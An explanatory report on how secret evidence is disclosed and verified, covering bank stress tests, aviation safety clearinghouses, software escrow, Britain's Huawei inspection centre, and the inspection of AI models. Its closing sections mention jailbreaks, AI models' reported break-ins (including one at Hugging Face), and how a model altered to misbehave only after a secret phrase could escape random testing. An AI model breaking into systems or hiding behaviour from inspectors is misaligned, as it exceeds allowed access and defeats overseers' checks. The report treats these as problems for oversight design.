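A stress test uses such records to estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. The calculation starts with the bank's capital, which is the owners' money and absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything:

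shortfall = capital required − (capital now + expected income − expected losses)

Suppose a bank must have $20 billion of capital left at the end of the recession. It has $35 billion now, would earn $30 billion and lose $50 billion. It would end up with $15 billion, so it has a shortfall of $5 billion.

The Federal Reserve and other supervisors ran stress tests on the 19 largest American banks, which held about two thirds of the banking system's assets. They published their method in April 2009 and the results on 7 May, including each bank's estimated losses on each main type of loan. Ten banks needed more capital, including Bank of America, which was short by $33.9 billion. Banks had six months to raise the money from investors, and the Treasury had promised to supply it if they couldn't. Bank shares rose the day after the results came out, and nine of the ten banks had met their targets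 by the November deadline. The tenth, GMAC, which mainly made car loans, needed the Treasury's money.

Europe published the results of its bank stress test on 23 July 2010. A committee of supervisors coordinated the test, but each country's authorities tested their own banks. Only seven of the 91 banks failed. Markets reacted little at first, and confidence soon got worse.

| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2010 | Europe, 2011 |
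|---|---|---|---|
| Banks tested | 19 | 91 | 90 |
| Banks short of capital | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Total shortfall | $74.6 billion | €3.5 billion | €2.5 billion |
| Who would supply missing capital | US Treasury | Each bank's own government | Each bank's own government |

Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed their 2010 stress tests. Ten weeks later, the Irish authorities told Allied Irish to raise another €3 billion. On 21 November Ireland asked for an international rescue, and a week later it agreed to an €85 billion package, including up to €35 billion for its banks.

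The test had also been lenient on government debt, which worried investors most that year. It marked down government bonds that banks held for trading but not those they planned to keep, which OECD economists estimated made up more than four fifths of the total.

### Detail or money?

A popular explanation for the difference is that the Americans published more. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve at the time, later said that the test had given anxious investors credible information about the losses to come. The Americans published estimates for each type of loan, so analysts could compare the supervisors' figures with their own.

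But Europe's supervisors also published results for each bank, though with less detail on loan losses. They even published most banks' holdings of government bonds, although several German banks withheld theirs at first. The difference in detail seems too small to explain such a different reception.

The other explanation is the Treasury's promise. If a bank's lenders expect the government to cover any capital shortfall, they don't need to know much about it. But the promise didn't calm the markets by itself. After the Treasury published its terms on 25 February 2009, bank shares kept falling until early March, then roughly doubled before the test results came out. The Federal Reserve had greatly expanded its bond purchases in the meantime, so share prices can't isolate the effect of either the promise or the test. Shareholders also had reason to dislike the promise, since new government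 capital would shrink their stake.

Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2010, looked at which banks' shares moved when the stress test results came out. Investors had already largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much, and the shares of banks with unexpectedly large shortfalls did worse. Investors therefore learned something from the sizes of the shortfalls, and would have learned much less from a list of passes and failures.

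Europe's next test is useful evidence of what detailed disclosure achieves without money to support weak banks. In July 2011 the new European Banking Authority (EBA) published about 3,200 figures for each bank. One German bank, Helaba, refused to let the EBA publish its results. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed comfortably but needed a rescue that October. Analysts could use the figures to run harsher tests, but this did more to show how weak the official test was than to reassure anyone.

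In March 2011, Ireland's central bank published detailed results from a stress test of four banks, for which it had hired an outside firm, BlackRock, to estimate loan losses. The test found that the banks needed €24 billion in new capital, and Ireland's international rescue had already set money aside for them. Investors found this test much more believable than the one that two of the same banks had passed the previous summer.

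The Treasury's promise probably mattered most because it let the supervisors be honest. They could fail ten of 19 banks because each of the ten had a way to fill its shortfall. A European supervisor who failed a big bank might have started a run on it and left a struggling government with the bill, so investors had good reason to suspect that a weak bank would pass. The published detail helped investors check the American results, but detail could not make a test credible when its supervisors could not risk failing a weak bank.

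### Can publishing too much do harm?

The most obvious danger of disclosure is a run. If supervisors announce that a bank is weak, depositors and lenders may withdraw their money and cause it to fail, even if it would otherwise have recovered.

Another danger is that information can destroy insurance, an argument that goes back to a 1971 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Suppose ten banks each have $1 billion to spare, and everyone knows that one of them will lose $5 billion, but not which. They would all gain by agreeing to put in $0.5 billion each to cover the loss, and all ten would survive. If a supervisor names the unlucky bank before they sign, the other nine have no reason to pay, and that bank fails.

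Both arguments suit calm times better than a crisis. By early 2009 lenders were already suspicious of nearly every large American bank, so secrecy no longer protected much. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), by Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which no disclosure is best in normal times but some disclosure is better in bad ones. The danger of a run also depends on whether anyone is ready to supply capital. A supervisor with no remedy has reason to keep quiet, but its silence, or a pass that nobody believes, can also start a run.

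Publishing the test itself carries a different risk. If banks know how the supervisors' models work, they can move into assets whose risks the models underestimate, and all the banks may end up exposed to the same underestimated risks. For this reason, the Federal Reserve kept much of its modelling secret for years. Banks complained that the secrecy kept them from challenging the calculations, and some of their trade associations sued. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and invite comments on them and on each year's scenarios. Michael Barr, one of its governors, objected that this would weaken the test.

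The banks' complaint is fair, because a secret model can be wrong for years without anyone outside noticing. But if banks help revise the model every year, its results may increasingly favor them. The Federal Reserve could instead publish the models and vary the scenarios without warning, so banks could check the calculations without knowing which recession to prepare for.

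## Aviation safety clearinghouses

Pilots and airlines report their mistakes confidentially to a clearinghouse, on the understanding that outsiders won't learn who made them. A clearinghouse is a body that pools information from many parties and publishes only combined results, or individual accounts with the identities removed. A bank stress test, by contrast, produces a result for each named bank. A clearinghouse also mostly works with what people send it and doesn't pass or fail anyone, whereas an inspector chooses what to examine and reaches a verdict on the inspected party.

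### A report's route through NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), according to AOPA, an American pilots' association.

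The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, but NASA has run it since April 1976. The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so pilots have good reason not to report their own mistakes to it. NASA does aviation research and has no power to punish them.

A pilot who misreads an instruction and descends 1,000 feet too low can report it to NASA on a form with a tear-off strip for names and contact details. NASA's staff may contact the pilot with questions, but they then send the strip back, usually within 72 hours, and keep no copy, according to FLYING, an aviation magazine. They also remove company names. Controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can file reports too.

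Expert reviewers check each report for urgent hazards and can send an alert to the FAA or anyone else who could fix the problem. Analysts then combine reports of the same event and add a selection to a public database. According to AOPA, this was about 7% of all reports in 2018. By September 2017, NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 alerts, or about one for every 230 reports.

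The FAA may not use a report filed with NASA, or anything it learns from one, to punish the person who filed it. It can still open a case if it discovers the mistake another way, such as from radar. But a pilot who reported the mistake within 10 days can usually avoid the penalty, although the finding of a violation stands. This applies only if the mistake was unintentional and the pilot had not broken the rules in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the names attached.

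The FAA (2021) says there has been no breach of confidentiality while NASA has managed the reporting system. The FAA funds the system, so it is not a neutral source, but the claim is fairly credible because a pilot punished over a leaked report would have good reason to complain.

### Flight data that airlines share through MITRE

An airliner's recorders also capture events that the crew missed and so could not report. Since 2007, airlines have pooled these recordings in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The FAA funds it, and an executive board of government and industry representatives directs it. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, handles the data. ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines.

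MITRE removes identifying details and combines flight recordings with radar data and written safety reports. It had to earn airlines' trust by showing that it could protect their data, keep it anonymous and still find problems they could fix.

The programme is non-punitive, and its rules let FAA analysts use only combined or anonymous data for purposes outside the programme. ASIAS also collects pilots' reports to their airlines, which have separate protection. Once a review committee accepts a report, nobody can use it as grounds for discipline.

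The limits apply even to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates crashes. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, its agreement with ASIAS forbids using the confidential data to measure a single contributor's safety. The NTSB may request data only about specific airline accidents, and it needs the executive board's approval to get the data and to publish them. The aviation industry therefore has a say in what the NTSB can tell the public, which is close to a redaction right.

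Since 2010 airlines have been able to compare their own figures with the combined ones. If an airline has 30 warnings of a certain kind per 10,000 flights and the combined rate is 20, it knows to look into the difference, but it doesn't learn which of its rivals are doing better. The comparison is also slow. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier for American Airlines, told investigators that its data took three to six months to appear.

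The first ASIAS study, completed in 2008, examined cockpit alarms that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. According to ASIAS, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a government and industry group, used the analysis to develop three safety measures and began adopting them in 2009. It is hard to tell how many crashes these measures prevented. The rate of fatal airline accidents had already fallen by 83% in the decade before ASIAS started.

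In 2008 ASIAS also began a study of midair collisions.

### The collision near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a PSA airliner that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was on a published route that crossed the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter at the route's maximum height could pass 75 feet below a landing airliner.

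NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists what was already on record about airliners and helicopters near the airport:

| Data system | Source | Close encounters | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone in aviation | 33 reports, 1988–2024 | Public |
| Airlines' voluntary reports | Pilots | 85 reports, 2020–2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | Controllers | 26 reports, 2011–2023 | FAA, ASIAS |
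| Mandatory reports | Controllers | 90 reports, 2013–2024 | FAA, ASIAS |
| ARIA, which ranks encounters by risk | Mainly radar | 15,214 within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, October 2021–December 2024 | FAA, ASIAS |
| PDARS, used mainly to study efficiency | Mainly radar | 348 within 500 feet, 2018–2025 | FAA |
| Army safety database | Army personnel | None, 2019–2025 | Army |

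In 85 of the 15,214 encounters, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Those 85 are much harder to dismiss than the rest, many of which may have been routine. The total includes cases where one pilot could see the other aircraft and had agreed to keep clear of it.

The FAA had the most data and made poor use of it. It had no standard definition of a close encounter and did not routinely add up the radar data. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, cites 874 automated alerts that ARIA produced for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the alerts as near midair collisions.

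ASIAS analysts could have used the ARIA data too, but weren't monitoring it. They relied on the collision alarms in airliners, which tell pilots to climb or descend. Those alarms don't sound below 900 feet, because they would go off too often during normal landings. So the analysts could see some risk farther along the river but not close to the runway, where the aircraft collided. The equipment gives a milder warning at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport didn't record it.

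The alarm rate left out the most dangerous part of the approach and made Washington look fairly safe. There were 13.9 alarms per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with a national average of 21.7.

PSA had access to its own pilots' reports and the ASIAS figures, but not to the radar data on close encounters. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS or monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it didn't know how often they flew above the route's height limit. Helicopter operators also rarely learned that they had set off an airliner's alarm. One operator that did find out changed its procedures.

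After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or closing the route. They later asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on helicopter pilots' charts. The FAA refused, partly because it used that term only for places on the ground.

NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* cites the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. But the first causes it lists are the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to review routes and data regularly or act on recommendations. More sharing might have helped PSA and the Army, but the FAA's own controllers had already warned it. A clearinghouse cannot make anyone act, and in this case the organisation that needed to act was also the regulator.

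The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. This seems sensible because aircraft appear on radar whether or not anyone volunteers a report, so publishing the locations of close encounters should do little to discourage pilots from reporting their mistakes.

### What pooled reports cannot show

Voluntary reports can show that a danger exists but not how common it is, because the number of reports depends on both how many events happen and what share of them people report. The audit board's deficiency rates have a similar limitation.

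Suppose pilots report 20% of an airport's 100 close calls one year and 50% of its 50 close calls the next. Reports rise from 20 to 25 even though the number of close calls halves.

Near Washington, pilots reported about 18 close calls with helicopters a year to their airlines. Radar showed about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet on just two helicopter routes. The two counts don't cover exactly the same flights, but the gap suggests that many pilots either didn't notice a close call or didn't report it. The waiver of penalties may also skew the reports NASA receives, since pilots gain the most from filing when they think the FAA has already spotted their mistake.

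Flight recordings solve part of this problem, but a combined figure reveals little about any one airline. If 44 of 45 equally large airlines have 18 warnings per 10,000 flights and the other has 108, the average is 20. The airline with 108 can see that it is far above average, but its passengers can't. Airlines might well refuse to share their data if passengers could see such comparisons, so ASIAS can't easily also be used to certify airlines.

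### Confidential sharing among AI companies

METR has reported on four AI companies together, but the companies also have their own standing arrangement. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share some safety information in confidence. By May 2026, the scheme had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

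- Vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways to get around a model's safeguards.
- Threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a company's systems and tamper with a model.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons or act without human control.

Companies may use what they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their tests or blocking a known attack. The forum also set up legal and technical protections for trade secrets, and rules to keep the exchange within competition law.

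The public learns very little from this scheme. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three publications: the announcement of the agreement, a progress update from February 2026 and the paper from May. They explain how the scheme works and say it has led to safety improvements, but they don't say how many reports the companies have exchanged or what any report revealed. The update, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", and says more detail will follow about guidance on prompts that could have both harmless and dangerous uses.

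The forum has good reason to publish less than NASA does, because an account of a pilot's mistake helps other pilots avoid it, whereas a working jailbreak helps people misuse a model. But this is no reason to withhold the number of reports in each category, or the number that led a company to change something. The forum is also an industry body, so the scheme has no outside organisation that, like NASA, receives the reports and decides what to publish.

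The Frontier Model Forum argues that governments should require reports only of clearly defined, serious incidents and leave near misses to voluntary sharing. It warns that companies will share less if taking part can oblige them to report to a regulator. The history of ASRS supports the view that people report more when reporting is safe. But NASA doesn't protect reports of accidents or crimes, and an AI clearinghouse with a similar rule would have to forward a case like OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face to the authorities.

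A clearinghouse also can't share what its members haven't noticed. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins because of OpenAI's public disclosure, not a confidential report, even though the forum's agreement was already 16 months old by then.

Others want to include more participants. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance has announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, citing aviation as a model (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to share about each. Wong pointed out that knowledge about the safety of the leading models currently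 comes from their developers, although the businesses and governments that use them also see serious failures and near misses. Reports from users would make such a scheme more like NASA's, and could include incidents that a developer had missed or preferred not to disclose.

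## Source code: escrow agents and the Huawei inspection centre

Source code is the text that programmers write and edit. Software companies usually keep it secret and give customers only the binary, the version that computers run and people can hardly read. This makes the product harder to copy, but also harder for customers to fix or check for security flaws. Some customers therefore arrange for a neutral agent to keep a copy of the code in case they need it. Britain went further with Huawei, a Chinese maker of phone and broadband network equipment, and had security-cleared staff examine its code for years.

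### Leaving code with an escrow agent

Suppose a hospital depends on a small company's software for its patient records. If the company goes bankrupt, there may be nobody left who can repair the system. The hospital and the company can prepare for this by signing a contract with an escrow agent. The company deposits its source code and build instructions with the agent, and adds each new version. The agent keeps everything secret and releases it to the hospital only if an event named in the contract occurs, typically that the company goes bankrupt, closes down or stops maintaining the software.

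A release usually works like this:

1. The hospital tells the agent in writing that a release condition has occurred.
2. The agent informs the supplier, which has a fixed period, often a couple of weeks, to object.
3. If the supplier doesn't object, the agent hands over the code.
4. If it does, the agent keeps the code until the two sides agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

Bankruptcy is hard to dispute because it is a matter of public record, but a supplier accused of "failure to maintain the software" can reply that the fault is minor or that a repair is on its way. The hospital may then wait months for code it needs now. Once it has the code, it can normally use it only to keep its own system running, and must keep it confidential.

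An AI developer could similarly deposit its complete safety test records with an escrow agent, which would release them to investigators after a serious incident. The records would stay confidential until then, and the developer would find it much harder to lose or rewrite them. But the investigators would still depend on the developer to have deposited complete and accurate records.

### What the deposit contains

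Escrow agents offer several levels of checking, and customers usually pay more for the thorough ones.

| Check | What the agent does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| File listing | Confirms that the files open and lists them | Files may be missing or out of date |
| Review of contents | Compares the files with the build instructions and the list of tools needed | The code may not build |
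| Test build | Builds the product on a clean computer | The result may differ from the customer's version |
| Comparison and trial | Compares the result with the customer's version and runs it | The code may be badly written or insecure |

An unverified deposit proves only that the supplier handed something over on a certain date. It could be the wrong version, or lack a password or a component from another company. Such faults can be accidental, since the supplier's programmers may not notice that a build relies on a file that exists only on their computers. The hospital would discover the problem after the supplier had collapsed, when it would be hardest to fix.

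### Committing to a file without revealing it

A supplier can also commit to the exact contents of a file without giving it to anyone, by publishing a cryptographic hash of it. This is a checksum, like those that TRACE records for research files, but designed so that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits.

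The supplier publishes the hash and keeps the file. If it later hands the file to a court or an inspector, they compute the hash again and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the file is the one the supplier had when it published the hash. To cheat, the supplier would have to prepare two files with the same hash in advance, which would take about 2^128 attempts with the best known general method. At a billion trillion attempts a second, that would take around ten billion years.

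The hash doesn't reveal a long and unpredictable file, but a short one can be easy to guess. If the file contains only the word "passed" or "failed", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. The usual solution is to add a long random number, r, before hashing:

published value = H(r followed by the file)

The supplier keeps r secret and reveals it with the file.

A hash commits the supplier to a file's contents, but those contents can still be false. The supplier could also publish hashes of ten different test reports and later reveal only the most flattering. To prevent this, the supplier should have to state in advance what each hash is for and eventually account for all of them.

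### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. The government considered Huawei a higher-risk supplier and wanted people it trusted to look for flaws in the company's products. Huawei owned the centre and paid for it.

The centre's staff worked for Huawei but needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Until they received it, usually after about six months, they worked under escort. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018). Huawei also had its own security requirements, and when the centre moved to a new building in 2018, the company's headquarters checked that the building was fit to hold all of Huawei's source code.

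The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products mattered to national security and approved the inspection centre's programme each year, so Huawei did not control what was examined. GCHQ also led the appointment of the inspection centre's senior managers. In 2018 the inspection centre had 38 staff. It evaluated 39 products that year and completed three evaluations of larger systems that combined several products.

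Since 2012 the centre had reported each flaw to the NCSC, the affected network operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases of national significance, it could delay giving Huawei the full details so that the operators could protect themselves first. The centre did so in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020).

The government set up the Oversight Board in 2014 to supervise the centre. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government departments, Huawei, the centre itself, and the operators BT and Vodafone. The board tried to reach consensus, but GCHQ had the final say. The board reported each year to the National Security Adviser, who decided how widely to distribute the report.

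### Auditing the centre's independence

Every year the Oversight Board hired Ernst & Young to check whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The British government paid for the audit, and the auditors had security clearance. They examined the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, choice of work and reporting, and whether Huawei supplied equipment and code on time. Huawei had some influence over the choice of auditor, because the board's chair and deputy chair both had to approve it.

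In the audits from 2018 to 2021, the auditors reported some lapses but no serious problems. In the 2020 audit year, Huawei delivered six of nine requested pieces of hardware late. The letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff also expired on 20 December, and Huawei replaced it late. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) concluded that the late deliveries had not harmed the centre's work.

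That year, a contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, which was a bigger problem than the lapses the auditors listed. The board called this freedom vital but gave no details of the contract, so outsiders can't tell which products the centre would otherwise have inspected.

The audit also didn't cover the quality of the centre's testing, the competence of its staff or whether the arrangement was a good idea. The NCSC reviewed the staff's competence separately and regularly called them world-class. It was well qualified to judge, but it also directed the centre's work and so had some stake in a good review. The many flaws the centre found are better evidence of its competence, although nobody outside could know how many it had missed.

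### What the inspectors found

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were "sufficiently mitigated". A year later the board said it could give only "limited assurance", partly because some important software from other companies would lose its regular support in 2020. Huawei planned to keep products that used this software in service for longer, so new flaws in it might go unrepaired.

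The next report, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), was much harsher. It described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security. In 2018 the centre had told operators about several hundred flaws and other issues, and some flaws from earlier versions remained. The law firm Skadden (2019) called the report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security by any national government.

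The centre compared two versions of Huawei's software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. Huawei had promised that the later version would be better. The inspectors looked at how each used OpenSSL, which is free and widely used security software. The earlier version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, from four different releases, and 304 partial copies. The later version improved on this, with six full and 17 partial copies, but it also appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

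The inspectors also counted instructions that copy data in memory. The unsafe kind doesn't check whether the data will fit, which can let an attacker overwrite other parts of memory. In one part of the base station that handled external communication, about 11% of the direct uses of one common group of copying instructions were unsafe. In some places, programmers had given an unsafe instruction a new name that included the word "SAFE", so a search of the source code for the unsafe name would miss it. The board suggested that some developers might be trying to hide bad practice instead of fixing it.

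Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board replied that this was only a proposed budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. The board had reason to be sceptical, because the NCSC had first demanded better control of Huawei's code in 2010, and in 2016 Huawei had rejected a report from the centre that described many of the same problems.

### Matching the code to the network

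The inspectors mainly studied source code in Banbury, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. If the binaries didn't match the source code, even a perfect review of the code could miss a flaw in the network.

Inspectors can test whether Huawei's binary came from the inspected code by building the product again from that code and comparing the two files. If they match, operators can use a hash to check that they have installed the same file. But two builds of the same code can differ for harmless reasons, such as a date stamp, a different tool version or the order in which the computer processes the files. The centre therefore looked for "binary equivalence", which allows such differences as long as the inspectors can explain them.

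The centre could not do this reliably for two reasons. Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only a subset of the source code. After the board objected, Huawei sent the code for all the products again, and every new package contained more code than the old one. The inspectors also found that Huawei could not consistently build the same binary from the same source. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different results each time.

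Huawei and the centre tried to fix the build process for four products. By the 2018 report, they had succeeded with one, a piece of broadband equipment. But no British operator could use that version, because it depended on other software versions that their networks didn't have. In 2019 the centre and the NCSC decided it would be better to redesign the whole process than to keep repairing it product by product.

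By the 2020 report, the centre had matched eight product builds. The NCSC still doubted that this would last, because each match came from a special project rather than Huawei's normal process. The work was harder because Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to examine each one.

A match shows that the inspectors read the right code, but not that the code is any good. The comparison also assumes that nobody has tampered with the build tools. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how a rigged compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary, could insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source. If the inspectors used the same rigged compiler as the supplier, their binaries would still match the supplier's.

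The board's findings don't show that Huawei's equipment had no back doors, although Huawei's *Rotating Chairman Guo Ping Responds to the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) presented them as confirmation of this. The NCSC had said it did not believe the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state, but this covered only the flaws it knew of. The centre couldn't rule out a back door in a binary when it couldn't confirm which code Huawei had used to build it. A deliberate back door can also look exactly like a careless mistake.

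### What "limited assurance" meant

The HCSEC Oversight Board could not give fuller assurance because it couldn't trace the inspected code to the networks, and because Huawei had no credible plan to fix its engineering. The board wanted to see improvements across several versions of several products, since Huawei's teams worked so differently that a good result for one product was weak evidence about the others.

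The board was judging whether Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment, and it said explicitly that the networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. It could give even limited assurance only because the centre had found so many defects. The NCSC knew where the existing equipment was weak and could, if necessary, tell Huawei how to repair it. The NCSC knew much less about equipment the centre had not yet examined, and warned that new products would probably have new problems.

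The 2017 verdict was more misleading. Anyone who read only the conclusion would have thought the risks were under control, although the HCSEC Oversight Board did not yet know whether the centre had inspected the right code. According to the board, that year's report had already described the incomplete code and the builds that nobody could repeat.

### Why Huawei couldn't stop the reports

Although Huawei paid for the inspections, the government chose the centre's managers, approved its programme and decided whether to publish its findings. The inspectors also needed government security clearances to keep their jobs.

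Huawei had no right to redact the board's reports. It could argue that something was commercially sensitive or had nothing to do with British security, and the board promised to consider such objections as far as its duty to report the risks allowed. Huawei's representatives could also object in meetings, but GCHQ could overrule them. All the members, including those from Huawei, agreed to the 2018 and 2019 reports. This makes it hard for Huawei to dismiss the findings as a hostile government's invention, though the members may have softened some of the wording to reach agreement.

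Huawei could have stopped cooperating, but it could hardly have hidden this, because the board published a report every year and the operators received the centre's results directly. Stopping would also have put its British sales at risk. By January 2020 the NCSC was advising operators to use equipment from high-risk suppliers only if the supplier had a plan that the NCSC had designed and supervised. Huawei's plan depended on the centre.

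The board published convincing detail without releasing the code. A competitor could learn almost nothing useful from the number of OpenSSL copies, but any software engineer can see that 70 is far too many. The precise location of a new flaw would help an attacker, so the centre gave it only to those who could fix it or protect the networks. The board also said in both reports that they contained its full analysis, with no confidential annex. Readers still had to trust the counts, but they could judge whether the counts supported the conclusion.

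The public still depended on the government's willingness to publish. The National Security Adviser could legally have kept a report secret, and both the government and the operators had reasons to avoid bad news about equipment already in the country's networks. The 2018 and 2019 findings are more credible for having been published despite this.

### Why Britain removed Huawei's equipment

The critical reports did not lead directly to a ban. In January 2020, ten months after the harshest one, the government decided to exclude high-risk suppliers such as Huawei from the most sensitive parts of the 5G network but let them supply up to 35% of the access network, which connects phones and other devices.

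On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions to stop Huawei from obtaining chips it had designed with American technology. On 14 July Britain banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* attributed the decision to the sanctions.

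The NCSC explained its reasoning in a technical summary. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips, or find a way to make chips without American technology. The NCSC doubted Huawei could do either safely, and cited the company's poor record in software engineering, which it knew about largely from the centre's work. The centre would also have to examine the new and untested tools behind such products. The NCSC doubted the centre could expand enough, because security specialists were in high demand.

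The sanctions also affected the inspectors. The centre was legally part of Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the American sanctions list, so Huawei might have been unable to send the centre equipment, designs or binaries to examine. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved the centre into a separate company that was not on the list, although Huawei still indirectly owned the centre. An inspector with its own legal identity from the start would have avoided this problem.

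Meyer (2020), in *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment*, gave a more political explanation, that the government had given in to pressure from the United States and many Conservative members of Parliament. Ministers went further than the NCSC recommended, which supports this explanation. In its summary, the NCSC recommended against using Huawei's redesigned 5G equipment but was prepared to keep managing the risks of what operators had already installed. Ministers ordered operators to remove that too, and the summary doesn't explain why.

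The sanctions were probably the decisive cause, since the government had known about the defects in January and still let Huawei stay. But the centre's findings made the sanctions more damaging, because the NCSC would have had more reason to trust Huawei's redesigned products if the company had been known for excellent engineering. The HCSEC Oversight Board said it had no part in the decision. That was a reasonable division of labour, since the board's task was to report on the risk, and ministers had to weigh that risk against the cost of new equipment and relations with the United States and China.

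### Is the inspected AI model the one in use?

An inspector who tests an AI model has a similar matching problem. The public wants to know about the model it uses, but the developer could give the inspector a safer version or change the model after the inspection.

Inspecting an AI model is easier in one respect than inspecting Huawei's software was, because the inspector can test the same file of weights that the developer plans to use, without building it from source code. The developer can publish a hash of the weights, and the inspector can confirm that it tested a file with that hash.

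But the weights are only part of the product. The developer adds hidden instructions, filters that block dangerous requests, and tools such as web search. It may store the weights with less precision to save money, which changes the hash and can slightly change the answers. Some services send easy questions to a smaller model. To identify the product, the developer would have to commit to all these parts.

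Outsiders also can't see which file a company's computers are using, since most people reach the leading models over the internet and receive only the answers. They could send the same questions to the inspected model and the public one, but this is a weak test for rare differences. If the two models differ on one question in 1,000, a hundred random questions would have only about a 10% chance of including such a question (1 − 0.999^100), and it would take about 3,000 to reach 95%. Models also often vary their answers to the same question, which makes real differences harder to identify. Random questions would almost certainly miss a change that appears only after a secret phrase. Hardware attestation, a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running, could provide more direct evidence.

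An inspector who wants to verify how a developer trained a model faces a problem closer to that of Huawei's unrepeatable builds. The inspector could read the training code and data, but would then have to show that this code and data produced the model's weights. Repeating a large training run would be very expensive, and small differences in how the chips do the arithmetic would usually lead to different weights anyway. The developer might also leave out some of the data, as Huawei left out some of its code. Recording hashes of the data and of intermediate versions of the model during training would help, but someone would have to check that the records were complete.

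Developers also update their products often. An inspector's verdict on an AI model should therefore identify the exact version tested and the changes that would require a new inspection. Requiring one after every small change would overwhelm the inspectors, much as the five versions of one base station added to the work in Banbury. But if the developer alone decides which changes are small, it can keep advertising a pass for a product that has changed greatly since the inspection.

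## METR's reviews of AI companies' unpublished evidence

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems. Huawei showed inspectors its source code because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain, but AI companies are under less pressure to open up to METR. METR has no legal power to demand evidence, so it has to negotiate with each company over what it may see and publish. Those terms changed a lot between October 2025 and November 2026.

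### Money and secrets

METR gets most of its funding from foundations and individual donors. A contract to advise the European AI Office provides a small part. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does get significant free access to the companies' models for its tests and research.

A company therefore can't threaten to stop paying METR, as a client can with an accounting firm. But it can refuse to give METR access again, and only a handful of companies have the evidence METR wants to see.

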